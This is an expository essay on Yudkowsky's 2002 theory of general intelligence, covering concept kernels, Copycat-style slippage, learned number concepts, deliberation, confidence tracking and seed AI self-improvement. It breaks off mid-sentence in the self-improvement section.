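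It was also unclear where the modality would end and the higher levels begin. Schoon (2001), in *Codic Cortex*, asked whether the modality would recognise that assigning teachers to classrooms is equivalent to colouring the nodes of a graph, a problem with known solution methods. Under the division Yudkowsky later drew in the paper, this looks more like work for concepts or deliberation, because it means relating two kinds of problem, rather than recognising one program in two forms.

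### The assumption behind the plan

Fehlinger (2000), in *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (6 of 6)*, thought that a "codic modality" stretched the usual idea of a sense too far. He drew on the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, who held that experience shapes a brain by selecting among its varied circuits, guided by built-in values. Fehlinger wondered how anyone could choose such values for code without running into all the difficulties of traditional AI. Yudkowsky replied that the modality only had to perceive a single function at first. He said it might come to see the styles of two programming languages as differently as people see smooth and wavy textures. He described the order of work as "First you code the modality, then you train the concepts", with thoughts taught afterwards.

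That sentence assumes that programmers decide which features a modality detects, how each stage builds on the one before and how the controllers reverse the process. It also assumes that the system then learns its concepts from experience, using features that already exist. Yudkowsky told Fehlinger that his method of dividing intelligence into functions did not by itself determine which layers programmers should code and which the system should learn. Giving the modalities to the programmers was therefore a separate judgement about what would work.

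In the paper he defended this judgement by arguing that the senses are the part of the brain closest to being hardwired, with clearly defined stages and sometimes single neurons in clear roles. They were also among the first specialised systems to evolve, and they depend less on the rest of the mind than later ones do. He added that AI researchers working on sensory systems were still making real progress.

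These are good reasons to expect a modality to have stages, and to think a team could work on one before the rest of the mind exists. They are weaker reasons for writing the features by hand, especially since he believed human senses partly wire themselves through exposure to the world. End-to-end training drops the plan to write features by hand.

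## Concepts as patterns that both recognise and alter imagery

Programmers write a DGI system's modalities, but the system has to learn its concepts from what the modalities deliver. Yudkowsky used "concept" to mean the mental content behind the words people combine into sentences. He thought AI researchers had underestimated how much a single concept contains.

### A triangular light bulb

Yudkowsky asked readers to close their eyes and picture a triangular light bulb without reasoning about it. He saw a pyramid with smoothed edges. Others might see a tetrahedron, or a fluorescent tube bent into a triangle. His image formed in less than a second, and he tried to reconstruct what must have happened in that time.

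Some process had to pick out the shape of a triangle and ignore other details, such as the colour of its lines. The flat triangle then conflicted with the solid bulb, and a pyramid replaced it. He guessed that his mind had tried several neighbouring concepts at once and kept the best fit. Next he noticed that a glass pyramid would have sharp edges that could cut someone, and the edges became round. The shape alone could not have caused this second conflict, so the image must have included knowledge from the concept "light bulb" that bulbs are made of glass.

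Formal logic treats a combination of two categories as their intersection, the set of things that belong to both. If "triangular" describes flat figures with three straight sides, no light bulb is triangular, yet people can easily picture a triangular light bulb. The combination is also asymmetric, since "triangular" alters "light bulb" and not the other way round. Yudkowsky thought "green light bulb" would be easier, as would "triangular parking lot", where the shape applies unchanged.

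The feature controllers build such an image in stages, and the system either resolves a conflict at the stage where it arises or sends it back up a stage. It accepts the first result that is good enough rather than searching for the best one, which Yudkowsky thought neurons would be too slow to do.

He offered the exercise as an illustration, not evidence, because introspection is unreliable and most of the process was invisible to him. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, whom he cited as an opponent, held that mental images are purely abstract. If so, the change from triangle to pyramid could happen entirely within a description, without visual feature controllers.

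### Slippage and the Copycat program

The move from triangle to pyramid is an example of what Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell called conceptual slippage. They studied it with Copycat, a program that solves letter-string puzzles. If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Most people answer ijl, because they see the change as replacing the rightmost letter with its successor. For kji the same rule would give kjj, but most people notice that the letters run backwards, let "rightmost" slip to "leftmost", and answer lji.

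*Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (Mitchell, 2001) discusses a harder case, xyz, at length. In Copycat's alphabet, z has no successor. But xyz stands at the end of the alphabet just as abc stands at the beginning, so the a in abc can correspond to the z in xyz. "Rightmost" then slips to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor". The new rule is to replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor, which gives wyz.

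Copycat runs many small pieces of code that look for groups, sequences and correspondences in the strings. It picks which piece to run at random, with a bias towards the more urgent ones. A network called the Slipnet holds the program's concepts and the distances between them, and a slip is more likely between concepts that are close together. *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1988) reports that a slip between two opposites brings every other pair of opposites closer together. One slip therefore encourages parallel ones, such as the two slips in the xyz puzzle.

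Copycat's Slipnet looks much like the semantic networks that Yudkowsky rejected, but its concepts describe letters that the program is examining, and the active concepts influence what it examines next. Copycat starts every problem with the same concepts and forms no new ones, because its designers were not studying concept formation. DGI, however, needs to explain where concepts come from.

### Three demands on a concept kernel

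Yudkowsky called the pattern at the core of a concept its kernel. He wanted a way of representing kernels that would meet three demands.

1. The kernel must work with a modality in both directions. Imagery satisfies a concept when the kernel matches what the feature detectors report. The system imposes a concept when the kernel acts through the feature controllers and changes the imagery.
2. The kernel, or the concept around it, must have enough internal structure for combinations such as "triangular light bulb". People can also pick out one facet of a concept deliberately, as in "tastes like chocolate" and "looks like chocolate".
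3. The system must be able to abstract new kernels from sensory experience with a feasible amount of computation.

He considered each of these a serious problem by itself, and thought that the difficulties multiply when a designer must solve all three together. A designer can easily meet one demand by giving up another. A programmer could write one routine to detect triangles and a second to draw them, but the system would have learned neither. A memory of one particular bulb takes little space to store and can be recalled as a picture, but it does not show which aspects of the bulb may change. A neural network can learn from examples to recognise bulbs, but its classifications do not show how to turn something else into a bulb.

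Suppose one candidate representation in 100 meets any given demand (an invented figure), and meeting one demand doesn't make meeting the others more likely. Then only one in 1,000,000 meets all three. Yudkowsky did not show that the demands are independent in this way, and in his simplest example they are not, because one small pattern largely meets all three.

### Red as a cluster

In the example game, an AI has to find the objects that open a lock. Red objects work, but the AI isn't told this. It has a modality that represents colour as three numbers, and it remembers its successes and failures.

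Here is how the calculation could go, with invented values for the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 100. Four objects have opened the lock so far:

(77, 18, 8), (83, 18, 12), (77, 22, 12), (83, 22, 8)

The keys' average colour is (80, 20, 10), and the standard deviations of the three numbers are 3, 2 and 2. If the standard deviation across all objects in the game is about 25 for each number, the keys form an unusually tight cluster. The AI can then store a kernel consisting of the feature (colour), the centre and the spread.

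To test a new object with colour (86, 22, 12), the AI subtracts the centre, which leaves differences of 6, 2 and 2. Dividing by the spreads gives 2, 1 and 1, and the overall distance is

√(2² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 2.4

The object is fairly close to the centre and worth trying. An orange object with colour (80, 50, 10) differs from the centre only in green, by 30 points, so its distance is 15. The result is a matter of degree, so some objects are better examples of red than others. To impose the concept, the AI loads the centre value (80, 20, 10) into the colour controller for an imagined object. The AI thus uses the same stored pattern for both recognition and imagination. The pattern also records which feature it is about, so the AI can identify the facet to use in a combination.

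Yudkowsky called a concept of this kind a surface concept, because nearly all the processing happens in the modality. In humans the modality does even more, since it already divides colours at fairly sharp boundaries. Clustering on a single feature cannot discover a relation between two features, such as keys being large when dark and small when light. It would also miss an alternation of red and green keys, because no single cluster contains both. But an AI that already has the concepts "red" and "green" can notice the alternation, so even simple concepts let it perceive more complicated regularities.

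Yudkowsky did not think a concept system needed to find every regularity. If the colours of the keys all lay on the surface of a sphere in colour space, a person would probably notice a few groups of colours and never form the concept of the sphere, even though the rule is mathematically simple.

Most of the computation would go into constantly looking for clusters and comparing each new image with a large store of concepts. He suspected that this comparison might take more computation than any other process in an AI. To reduce it, he proposed finding possible matches with a test that takes little computation, then confirming them with a more demanding one. He compared this to Copycat's "parallel terraced scan", in which a program explores many possibilities a little and puts more effort into those that look promising.

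### A red lemon

Imposing red on an imagined lemon is harder than producing a patch of red. If the AI gives every point of the lemon the colour (80, 20, 10), the lemon loses its texture, the edges within its outline and the shading that made it look round, leaving a flat red shape.

A real red lemon would not be the same colour everywhere. If its shaded side receives half as much light as the other side, the colour there is (40, 10, 5). By the distance measure above, that is about 14 from the centre of the red cluster, nearly as far as the orange object. The concept therefore has to apply to the colour of the surface, not the colour of each point. In the equation for colour vision, it must change what the surface reflects (S) but not the light falling on it (E). Yudkowsky thought that the kernel acts on a high-level feature, the colour of an object, and that the change then spreads down through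 the lower features together with the lemon's shape and texture.

This was also why he doubted generic neural networks. He accepted that a network could easily learn to detect red from examples of red and non-red things. The obvious way to score imposition is by how strongly the altered image satisfies the red detector, but a flat red patch may then score higher than a well-shaded red lemon, and a network could also score well by recalling an unrelated red object. He wrote that a network might be trained to make the smallest change that works, but he was not sure that "smallest" was the right rule. He strongly doubted that human minds learn concepts this way.

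The argument shows only that one training signal would be bad. Networks might still learn imposition from a different objective, such as one that rewards a picture for looking like a real red lemon. The argument also assumes that somebody trains the network specifically to impose concepts, but researchers who steer a language model use directions that it learned while doing something else.

### Typical members and vague boundaries

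Yudkowsky wanted kernels with a centre and a vague boundary partly because human categories seem to work that way. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, a psychology teaching module, explains that most concepts have no strict definition and that people organise them around the best examples. Much of the evidence came from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who reported in *Principles of Categorization* (1978) that people largely agree on how good an example something is, even when they disagree about where the category ends. They are also quicker to confirm that a typical member belongs than an atypical one. English speakers can say that a penguin is "technically" a bird, but it would be odd to say this of a robin.

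The cluster for red reproduces such differences, because some colours lie nearer to the centre than others. But Rosch warned that prototypes "do not constitute any particular model of processes, representations, or learning". A mind could show the same effects by storing examples and comparing new things with them, or by counting how often each attribute occurs. Her findings are evidence that concepts do not consist only of strict definitions, but they do not favour Yudkowsky's kernels over these alternatives.

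She also found that one level of category is psychologically basic. "Chair" is at this level, "furniture" is above it and "kitchen chair" is below. Chairs have similar shapes and people use them with similar movements, while pieces of furniture have little in common. Basic categories also appeared to be the most general ones that a single mental image can represent. Yudkowsky acknowledged in a note that "light bulb" is a basic category, and repeated the linguist George Lakoff's warning against assuming that all categories resemble basic ones. Evans and Green (2006) recount in *Categorisation* how Lakoff developed his own theory of meaning from Rosch's results. The warning matters for DGI because a theory of concepts as patterns in imagery works best for things that people can picture.

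Another difficulty is that DGI forms concepts from features, while some features seem to depend on concepts. Rosch had at first regarded attributes such as wings and feathers as simply present in the world. But her subjects listed "seat" as an attribute of chairs, which means little to someone who does not yet know what a chair is. They also called a piano large, which is true for furniture but not for buildings. DGI can partly accommodate this, because Yudkowsky held that a new concept becomes part of what the mind perceives and helps it find further regularities. However, programmers would still have to supply the features for the earliest concepts.

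While editing a draft, he came across a 1999 paper by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou that already described concepts as patterns drawn from perception that combine to produce mental images. He gave Barsalou full credit for publishing this central idea first.

### Five without counting

An AI cannot form every concept by focusing on a feature that it already detects. Yudkowsky gives the example of the strings hcfrb, yhumd, exbvb and gxqrc, which each have five letters, unlike ndaxfw, qiqa, r, rvm and zinw. An AI whose modality does not detect number has no feature by which to cluster the first four.

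He proposed that such an AI could still recognise five by recalling an example of five things and picturing it beside the new group. It then matches objects in the example one-to-one with objects in the group until one side runs out. If neither side has an object left over, the group satisfies "five".

This is much slower than a built-in counter, but the AI can alter the parts of the procedure to get other concepts.

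| Change to the test | Resulting concept |
|---|---|
| Allow leftovers in the new group | Five or more |
| Allow leftovers in the example | Five or fewer |
| Require leftovers in the new group | More than five |
| Compare two new groups with each other | The same number |

(The 2002 text has the first two results the wrong way round. A group of seven leaves two objects over, so a test that permits this accepts larger groups, not smaller ones.)

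The concept "the same number" is simpler than "five" because it doesn't require a remembered example. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI would have to learn "the same number" before "five", and he described a way for it to do so.

1. The AI learns that objects persist and do not appear or vanish by themselves. He expected the modality to supply much of this.
2. From tasks such as putting pegs into holes, it learns that one peg cannot fill two holes and two pegs cannot share one.
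3. It learns to notice when a matching is incomplete because something is left over.
4. It combines these ideas into one-to-one matching, which is the relation "same number as".
5. It finds that all the correct answers in some task match a single example one-to-one, and forms the concept "five" from that example and the matching test.

Learning a concept in small steps makes mistakes easier to trace. If an AI tried to learn "five" all at once and its test failed, it might not discover that the cause was an object it had used twice. Carl Feynman, who discussed the paper with Yudkowsky, pointed out that one-to-one matching sorts all groups into classes that correspond to the natural numbers, with every group of five in one class and every group of six in another. Yudkowsky left the general concept of number for another occasion.

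He took his building blocks from Copycat so that nobody could accuse him of inventing them for numbers. Copycat makes analogies using correspondences, and it prefers complete ones but doesn't require them. In a 1988 run that Hofstadter and Mitchell published, the program changed pqrs to pqrt without finding a counterpart for the b in abc, and they explained that an analogy need not match every part. A test for five must fail if any item is left unmatched, so the AI would need to learn to require complete correspondences from tasks like the one with the pegs.

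### What a built-in counter would lack

Yudkowsky admitted that "five" was in one way a poor example, because any AI developer would think of building in a number sense, but he argued that the learned concept would still be better. Suppose that programmers give the billiard-ball modality a detector that instantly counts up to 4,294,967,295 (2³² − 1) balls. The AI could count five balls but not five groups of balls, unless the programmers had also thought of groups. It would need another extension to count events perceived through two different senses, and another to count its own thoughts.

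The detector has the two defects of hand-made content that he called opacity and isolation. It is opaque because the AI cannot take it apart, and so cannot turn "five" into "five or more" by relaxing one condition. He cited Lenat's report that the hardest part of building EURISKO was dividing its rules of thumb into pieces so that a change would occasionally improve a rule instead of ruining it. The concept would also be isolated, because the AI would not have first learned about matching and leftovers. Similarly, an AI that had "triangle" but not "pyramid" would have trouble with the triangular light bulb.

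Yudkowsky himself reported some animal evidence against his view. Experimenters trained rats to press one lever after two tones or two flashes and another after four of either. When the rats got two tones and two flashes together, they pressed the lever for four. Their sense of number, presumably inborn, therefore worked across hearing and sight without anyone extending it. Yudkowsky replied that evolution tends to produce much smoother designs than human programmers do. So his objection applies to a hasty programmer's counter, and leaves open whether a better built-in counter could avoid these defects.

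### Microtasks

Yudkowsky thought a mind learns to use a concept by using it, and that it should remember needing the concept and succeeding with it. He therefore did not want programmers simply to show an AI groups of five and wait for it to generalise. He planned to set the AI small challenges, which he called microtasks, in its simulated worlds, in order of increasing difficulty.

A microtask for "five" in the billiard world might consist of a series of gates. At each gate the AI sees four arrangements of balls, each beside a ball that serves as its button. The AI controls one ball and chooses an arrangement by moving this ball against that arrangement's button. Another ball then moves to signal success or failure, and the next gate appears. The arrangement with five balls is always correct, whatever their sizes, positions or movements.

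Yudkowsky suggested that passing ten gates in a row at the first attempt should count as success. With two choices at each gate, an AI that guessed would have a one in 1,024 chance of doing this. If the AI thought so fast that it might still succeed by luck, the programmers could require 20 gates, which would reduce the chance to one in 1,048,576. Ten gates with four choices each would give the same odds.

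An AI that passes every gate may have learned the wrong concept, even when luck has been ruled out. If it takes about the same time to process each ball, it could pass by choosing the group that takes about 20 milliseconds to process. Psychologists made a similar mistake with infants, when an experiment that seemed to show a sense of number turned out to show sensitivity to the total length of the objects' outlines. The designer of a microtask therefore has to vary the examples until "five" is the simplest rule that still works.

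Concepts that depend on physical behaviour would require the AI to move things. To teach one-to-one matching, Yudkowsky imagined nine pegs and three rooms with four, three and two holes. The AI must divide the pegs among the rooms before putting any into holes, so a wrong division leaves one room with too few pegs and another with too many.

He expected all this to take programmers a great deal of work, and conceded that putting virtual pegs into virtual holes would be impressive only if what the AI learned carried over to harder problems. The AI would also have to understand buttons and choices before it could learn anything from a microtask, so the programmers would have to give it some starter concepts.

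## Thoughts and deliberation in the 2002 theory

Yudkowsky compared a concept to a brick and a thought to a house, and added that the two differ even when the house is a single brick. The concept "bird" is stored in long-term memory. When someone thinks "bird" and a particular bird comes to mind, the concept has become a one-word thought, because it has changed the contents of the mental workspace.

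Most thoughts combine several concepts, and the combination has to specify which concept acts on what. In "that is a telephone", the word "that" picks out an object already in the imagery, and the rest of the sentence applies the concept "telephone" to it. Yudkowsky thought people use both grammar and meaning to turn a string of words into such a structure. They process grammar faster, but a clash of meaning can make them revise the structure. Someone who has just read "time flies like an arrow" may start to read "fruit flies like a banana" the same way, until the image of flying fruit makes them regroup the words.

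The changed imagery then prompts the next thought, and Yudkowsky believed the complexity of this level came from this cycle between thoughts and imagery. A thought doesn't have to spell out all its consequences, because the modalities keep the image coherent. For example, a person who imagines pulling the bottom can out of a stack doesn't need a separate thought to make the other cans fall.

### Imagery with nothing to picture

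The cycle needs imagery even when a thought is about something that nobody can picture. Yudkowsky's example was an object known only to cost $1,000. Adding the concept "red" gives a red object that costs $1,000, but there is no shape to colour. He held that the concept stays attached for later use. If the object comes into view, the kernel for "red" can help to recognise it. Even before then, a mind that believes all penguins are green can compare the two descriptions and conclude that the object is not a penguin.

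This looks like the symbolic reasoning that Yudkowsky had rejected. He replied that a mind knows red excludes green only because it has seen both colours. People also use sensory machinery for abstract problems, as when a programmer pictures an "if-then" instruction as a fork in a path. Even if one step can work on descriptions alone, a whole train of reasoning may not. He expected a young AI to need full pictures in many cases where a person could do without them.

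Goertzel thought people sometimes pass from one abstraction to another with no imagery in any familiar sense. He added that visual thinking works well for calculus but poorly for abstract algebra, where pictures can mislead because the structures have symmetries quite unlike those of three-dimensional space. Yudkowsky answered that by imagery he meant working memory, both in the senses and in perceptual systems not tied to a single sense, such as those that perceive number or track objects and their properties. Houston had already asked why the draft never mentioned working memory, although it seemed to describe the two parts that psychologists divided it into, one for speech sounds and one for visual and spatial information.

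Yudkowsky's definition makes the theory harder to refute, because almost anything a person holds in mind counts as imagery. The theory still includes one definite claim, that abstract contents of the workspace behave much like sensory ones and interact freely with them.

### How a thought arises

Yudkowsky divided the origin of a thought into suggestion and selection. A sequitur is a built-in process that suggests a single thought from the current imagery. The suggestion then interacts with the rest of the imagery, and he called each interaction a resonance. Both a good fit and a conflict make a suggestion more interesting. A suggestion with no resonances usually goes no further.

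His main example was the thought "X is a Y!" Suppose a guest takes a thick book from a shelf and something rattles inside.

1. A background process compares the object with stored concepts and finds that it may match "box". The guest was not looking for boxes.
2. The suggestion meets the rest of the imagery. It conflicts with the title on the spine but fits the rattle. It also matters how useful and how rare the concept "box" has been, and how much attention the guest is already paying to the book.
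3. If the resonances are strong enough, the guest thinks "this book is a box!" The thought attaches the concept to the object and shifts attention to that fact.
4. Sequiturs now work mainly on this part of the imagery. One might suggest "it has pages, so it can't be a box", which would prompt another look. Another might suggest "why is this book a box?"

The last suggestion leaves an open question in the imagery. If the guest happens to remember that burglars once broke into the house, the memory resonates strongly with the question and leads to the answer that the box hides valuables.

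The balance between suggestion and selection varies. When a hand touches a hot stove, the suggestion takes over at once. In other cases the mind may test many weak suggestions in parallel, and most of the intelligence lies in selecting among them.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that sequiturs resemble the rules of thumb in Lenat's EURISKO but put the two on different levels. One sequitur produces all thoughts of the form "X is a Y", while the mind has to learn anything it knows about books and boxes. The resemblance did not surprise him, because AI researchers had modelled their rules on thoughts they could observe in themselves.

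The paper gives no formula for resonance and describes only a few sequiturs. Yudkowsky knew that a programmer could keep finding factors that might matter. He answered that evolution had needed only a collection of processes that sometimes produced adequate thoughts. This is a reason to think the problem has a solution, but it gives a programmer little guidance on where to start.

### Questions, goals and beliefs

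Yudkowsky called a question a "thought magnet" and a goal an "action magnet". A football fan who wonders who will win tomorrow's match has a question, and any answer would satisfy it. A player who wants the home team to win has a goal. Only a home win would satisfy it, and it affects how the player trains. Yudkowsky thought a mind could let questions spread more freely than goals, because stray thoughts are less dangerous than stray actions. A data structure is a question only if it influences which thoughts arise, and a goal only if it influences what the system does, whatever label a programmer gives it.

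If the answer to a question is important and hard to find, the mind may also adopt the goal of finding it, and can then plan an experiment or choose a method.

One sequitur searches for a belief about what would cause the goal. Somebody who wants light in a room recalls that pressing the switch turns on the lamp, and pressing the switch becomes a possible subgoal. Yudkowsky regarded this search as one process among many, whereas many classical AI theories treated a simplified version of it as the core of thought. In his account, the search depends on concepts to describe the goal, learned associations to find the right belief without trying every one, and modalities to hold the description. It also doesn't establish that the action is a good idea, since the light might wake a sleeping child.

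Beliefs fall between the levels of concepts and thoughts. The mind learns and stores them as it does concepts, but their structure is more like that of sentences. Some come from generalising over experience and others from reasoning with earlier beliefs, and the strongest have both kinds of support. In a logic textbook, a belief of the form "if A, then B" leads to the conclusion B whenever A holds. Yudkowsky thought a mind that always applied this rule would produce many useless conclusions. It needs to consider, for example, how rarely the belief applies and whether its conclusion is relevant to an open question.

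He also described what it would take for an AI to hold a belief rather than store a sentence. Suppose an AI in the billiard-ball world believes that all red balls are gigantic. When it imagines a red ball, the ball must be gigantic. If it perceives that a ball is red before it perceives the ball's size, it must expect a large ball, and if the ball turns out to be small, the surprise must count against the belief. Any serious doubt about the belief must carry over to the conclusions the AI draws from it.

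### Confidence and its sources

To pass doubt along in this way, the mind has to track what each conclusion relies on. Yudkowsky called these links reliances and distinguished them from causes in the world. A person who hears a rooster may expect the sun to rise soon. This expectation relies on the rooster's accuracy, but the person does not think the crowing makes the sun rise.

Suppose that an AI is 50% confident of A, "object X is blue", and 50% confident of B, "blue objects are large". Together they imply that X is large. If A and B are independent, the chance that both are true is

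0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Now suppose that both follow with certainty from a third assertion C, which has a confidence of 50%, and that neither has any other source of doubt. They are then true or false together, and the chance that both are true is 0.5. (These figures measure only the support from this argument, since X might be large for some other reason.)

Between these extremes, suppose that A and B each follow from C with an independent 10% chance of error. The probability that both are true is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. An AI that stored only a probability for each assertion would have 0.45 for both A and B. Multiplying these would give about 0.20, half the correct figure, because it counts the doubt about C twice.

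Yudkowsky proposed that a mind should keep a set of uncertain sources for each assertion. If A and B both rely on {C}, a conclusion drawn from them also relies on {C}, because a set contains each item only once. The set can omit links that are almost certain. But if new evidence suggests that X is red, "X is blue" itself becomes doubtful, and the set grows to include both C and "X is blue".

The set preserves information that a single probability would lose. Four independent assertions at 80% have a joint probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, which is nearly the same as one assertion at 40%. But confirming one of the four raises the joint probability only to about 0.51, while confirming the single assertion raises its probability to 1. Yudkowsky thought the human sense of this difference might be useful, although people also make well-known mistakes with probabilities. He suggested giving an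 AI two measures of confidence, one that resembled human confidence and one that followed the arithmetic.

He also used reliances to explain how a mind could distinguish kinds of imagery without programmers writing a label for each. A counterfactual scenario is a consistent set of assertions that all depend on something the mind firmly disbelieves. A prediction is an assertion, supported by other beliefs, about something the mind has not yet sensed.

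### Why people talk to themselves

People turn many of their thoughts into sentences even when nobody is listening. Yudkowsky suspected that this resulted from how thought and language evolved together.

He began by asking why other animals have so little language. Rats can associate a signal with an action, so association cannot be the obstacle. He guessed that the hard step is for a word to bring a category to mind when no member of it is present, and for the mind to hold the category until a member appears. This ability keeps "red" attached to the unseen $1,000 object. He suspected that it first evolved for some purpose other than communication and then made symbols possible. After that, thought and language could each use the other's mechanisms. Once thought depended on a few mechanisms from language, inner speech would persist whether or not it had a use of its own.

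It might still have one. He suggested that people may notice and remember their thoughts more easily as heard speech, or that they understand themselves with the same skills they use to understand other speakers.

Yudkowsky concluded that an AI could deliberate with structures of concepts without ever turning them into sentences, provided that its design reproduced in some other form everything that human thought borrowed from language. He gave two examples of what the design must reproduce, a form of thought that is open to introspection and a way to specify which concept acts on which, but no complete list. Programmers might need to translate the AI's thoughts to observe it, but true conversation could come much later, perhaps as a skill that the AI learned like any other.

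Yudkowsky and Goertzel also argued about inner speech. Yudkowsky had listed six thoughts that alternated between finishing a paper and wanting ice cream. He said the two trains of thought could overlap in time, but the sentences would come one after another. Goertzel replied that the first three seemed simultaneous to him, and that he would need hard neurological proof to believe otherwise. Yudkowsky answered that people want several things at once all the time, but he thought it was impossible to pronounce several inner sentences at once. Neither man offered better evidence than introspection. Yudkowsky added that an AI without inner speech would probably still have to distinguish its active thoughts from background events.

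### Trains of thought that can change course

Deliberation requires a sequence of thoughts. Yudkowsky wanted this sequence to arise mainly from sequiturs, attention and open questions rather than from a fixed procedure written by programmers, because a train of thought could then change direction without breaking down. For example, if the guest cannot explain the hollow book, the question remains open and the guest can go on to other thoughts.

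Contradictions show the difference more clearly. In classical logic, any statement Q follows from a contradiction, because P implies "P or Q", and "P or Q" together with not-P implies Q. A program that applies these rules without restriction can therefore prove any statement once its database contains one contradiction. In DGI, a contradiction attracts attention and raises the question of which belief to distrust.

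Yudkowsky's most elaborate example was the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", which television heroes use to destroy computers. He imagined that a sufficiently advanced AI would handle it as follows.

1. It reasons that if the sentence is true, then what it says holds, so it is false.
2. It reasons that if the sentence is false, then what it says does not hold, so it is true. This leads back to the first step.
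3. After a few rounds it notices that two kinds of thought keep recurring. It has formed categories, as it does for balls or colours, but this time from its own thoughts.
4. The repetition becomes interesting in itself and draws attention away from the loop.
5. The AI proves that every thought of one kind leads to the other. It now knows that the loop will never end, and has more to go on than the fact that it has not ended so far.

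A programmer could also stop the loop by limiting the number of steps, but the same limit might cut off a long argument that was making progress, and the AI would learn nothing about the sentence.

The third step requires what Yudkowsky called a reflective percept, an event inside the mind that the mind can perceive. He admitted that an AI with few sequiturs and no such perception might loop through the paradox forever. He also wrote that nobody would know whether his account was right until somebody tried it.

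### Four grades of binding

Yudkowsky needed a way to tell whether any of this thinking was about the world. An observer can often find some match between a program's data and reality, but the match may exist only in the observer's head, as with the random labels in a semantic network. He therefore ranked models in four grades by what a system can do with them. Suppose a ball can slide without friction along a track and is now 10 centimetres from the left end.

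1. In a sensory binding, something in the AI's model matches something in the world. Here the model contains the number 10, which matches the ball's position. (Yudkowsky told Goertzel that he might have to replace the word "sensory", since he meant any static correspondence that somebody claims.)
2. In a predictive binding, the AI correctly predicts what will happen. It finds that the ball is moving right at 5 centimetres a second and predicts that it will be at 35 centimetres after five seconds.
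3. In a decisive binding, the AI predicts the results of several possible actions and picks the best. It can start the ball at 2, 5 or 8 centimetres a second and wants it at 50 centimetres after five seconds. The predictions are 20, 35 and 50, so it chooses 8.
4. In a manipulative binding, the AI invents actions to reach a goal. It can start the ball at any speed and wants it at 43 centimetres after five seconds. It works backwards and gets (43 − 10) / 5 = 6.6 centimetres a second. If another ball is in the way, it also has to think of moving that ball first.

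The fourth grade becomes necessary when there are too many possible actions to try. An AI can predict the results of 20 actions one by one, but there are 26¹⁰ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁴) ways to type ten lowercase letters. In that case the AI needs a belief about causes that it can apply in reverse, as with the formula for the speed. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI without such a belief analyse the relation between action and result, or make small changes and learn which ones bring the result closer to the goal.

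In his view, truth and usefulness are distinct, and beliefs are useful because they are true, but usefulness is harder to fake.

### From goals to actions

For goals, Yudkowsky kept a definition from classical decision theory. The value of an event E is its own value u(E) plus the values of the later events F that it may lead to, each multiplied by its predicted probability:

V(E) = u(E) + Σ P(F | E) × u(F)

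A mind can't work out this sum again for every movement, so it uses subgoals. Somebody who needs milk wants to be at the shop, and so wants to drive there, without reconsidering each time why milk is worth having. But a subgoal gets its value from the prediction that it will lead to the goal, and only as far as that prediction holds. Driving at midnight still gets the person to the shop, but the shop is closed, so the drive has no value as a way to get milk. An action may also have side effects that block the goal or do more harm than the goal is worth.

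Planning differs from prediction in other ways. If a train will arrive whether or not a passenger waves at it, the predictions with and without waving both support the belief that it will arrive, but they give the passenger no reason to wave. Planning also requires knowledge of causes. A falling barometer predicts a storm well, but pushing the needle back up does not prevent the storm.

Many goals cannot be achieved directly. A writer can choose each keystroke but cannot directly set the quality of a paragraph to Shakespeare's level, and has to work through intermediate goals such as correct spelling and fewer needless words. A bicycle designer similarly gets from "good transport" to "fast propulsion", then to pushing on the ground, to a wheel, and eventually to spokes and tyres. Yudkowsky thought explanation, prediction, discovery, planning and design all fill gaps in a model of causes and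 effects. For example, explanation fills gaps about the past, and design fills gaps in the model of a tool.

He left the choice of ultimate goals out of the paper and referred readers to his longer work on the subject. He did not want an AI to copy the human arrangement, in which evolution gave people several separate drives instead of the single aim of reproducing. This is why people can want sex and still use contraception.

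### Deliberation about the lower levels

An AI could also apply the four grades of binding to itself. Yudkowsky imagined one called Aisa that can sense when it uses a certain rule of thumb. It learns to predict when it will use the rule and how well the rule will work. It then assigns more computing power to the rule in situations where that has helped. At this point, he thought, the name "Aisa" means more to the system than G0025 would.

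In his view, an AI must also treat its own actions differently from those of other AIs before it can say "I", and planning gives an example. The first step of a plan is pointless unless the AI will also take the later steps. It can only predict what another AI will do, but its own future actions are partly up to it. He thought that an AI whose beliefs and plans reflected this difference could legitimately say "I", although he did not claim that this would make it conscious.

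People have this kind of control only near the top of their minds. They can think about their thoughts, but they cannot inspect a concept's kernel, rewrite a sequitur or rewire their neurons. Yudkowsky's explanation was that deliberation evolved last, so the older levels had little time to adapt to it, and evolution cannot go back and reorganise them. He compared this to the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter "words" of DNA specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Using a spare word for a new amino acid would disrupt proteins throughout the body unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Yudkowsky looked back on the paper in *My Naturalistic Awakening* and still considered the contrast between blind selection and foresight a major insight.

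Unlike people, a seed AI was to be able to rewrite its own routines. Suppose it deliberates about its own performance, finds that it wastes time searching for relevant concepts, and rewrites the search routine. Relevant concepts now come up sooner, so it has better thoughts and deliberates better, which may help it find the next improvement. The division into levels also let Yudkowsky answer the objection that an intelligence could not improve itself because the process would be circular. The AI would use deliberation to improve a search routine, which is not itself intelligent, and would not have to change "intelligence" all at once.

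To improve itself, an AI would need to understand its own code as well as have permission to edit it. Yudkowsky described four stages of understanding. At the first, the AI can make code faster without changing the algorithm. At the second, it understands the purpose of a piece of code, so it can see what two different programs for the same purpose have in common. At the third, it can connect a measurement, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind, with the algorithm responsible, and invent an alternative. At the fourth, it can trace the connection from its general idea of intelligence, through its own thinking, to its source code.

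Even a small improvement can be hard to judge. Yudkowsky described a piece of code that repeatedly checks whether the current imagery meets certain conditions and, if it does, proposes a particular concept. Suppose that each check takes 1 unit of computation, that the conditions hold once in 1,000 checks, and that the code then saves 500 units of searching. The average saving is 0.5 units per check, which is less than the check itself takes, so the code makes the AI slower. If the conditions held once in 100 checks, the average saving would be 5 units and the code would make the AI faster.

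Yudkowsky distinguished this kind of progress from the growth of human culture. Knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brains that acquire it have stayed nearly the same. In a seed AI, the improvements would also change the system that makes them. He expected this to achieve little at first, but compared the later possibilities to a row of dominoes.

A simple series shows what the comparison implies. If each improvement leads on average to r further improvements, one improvement produces a total of

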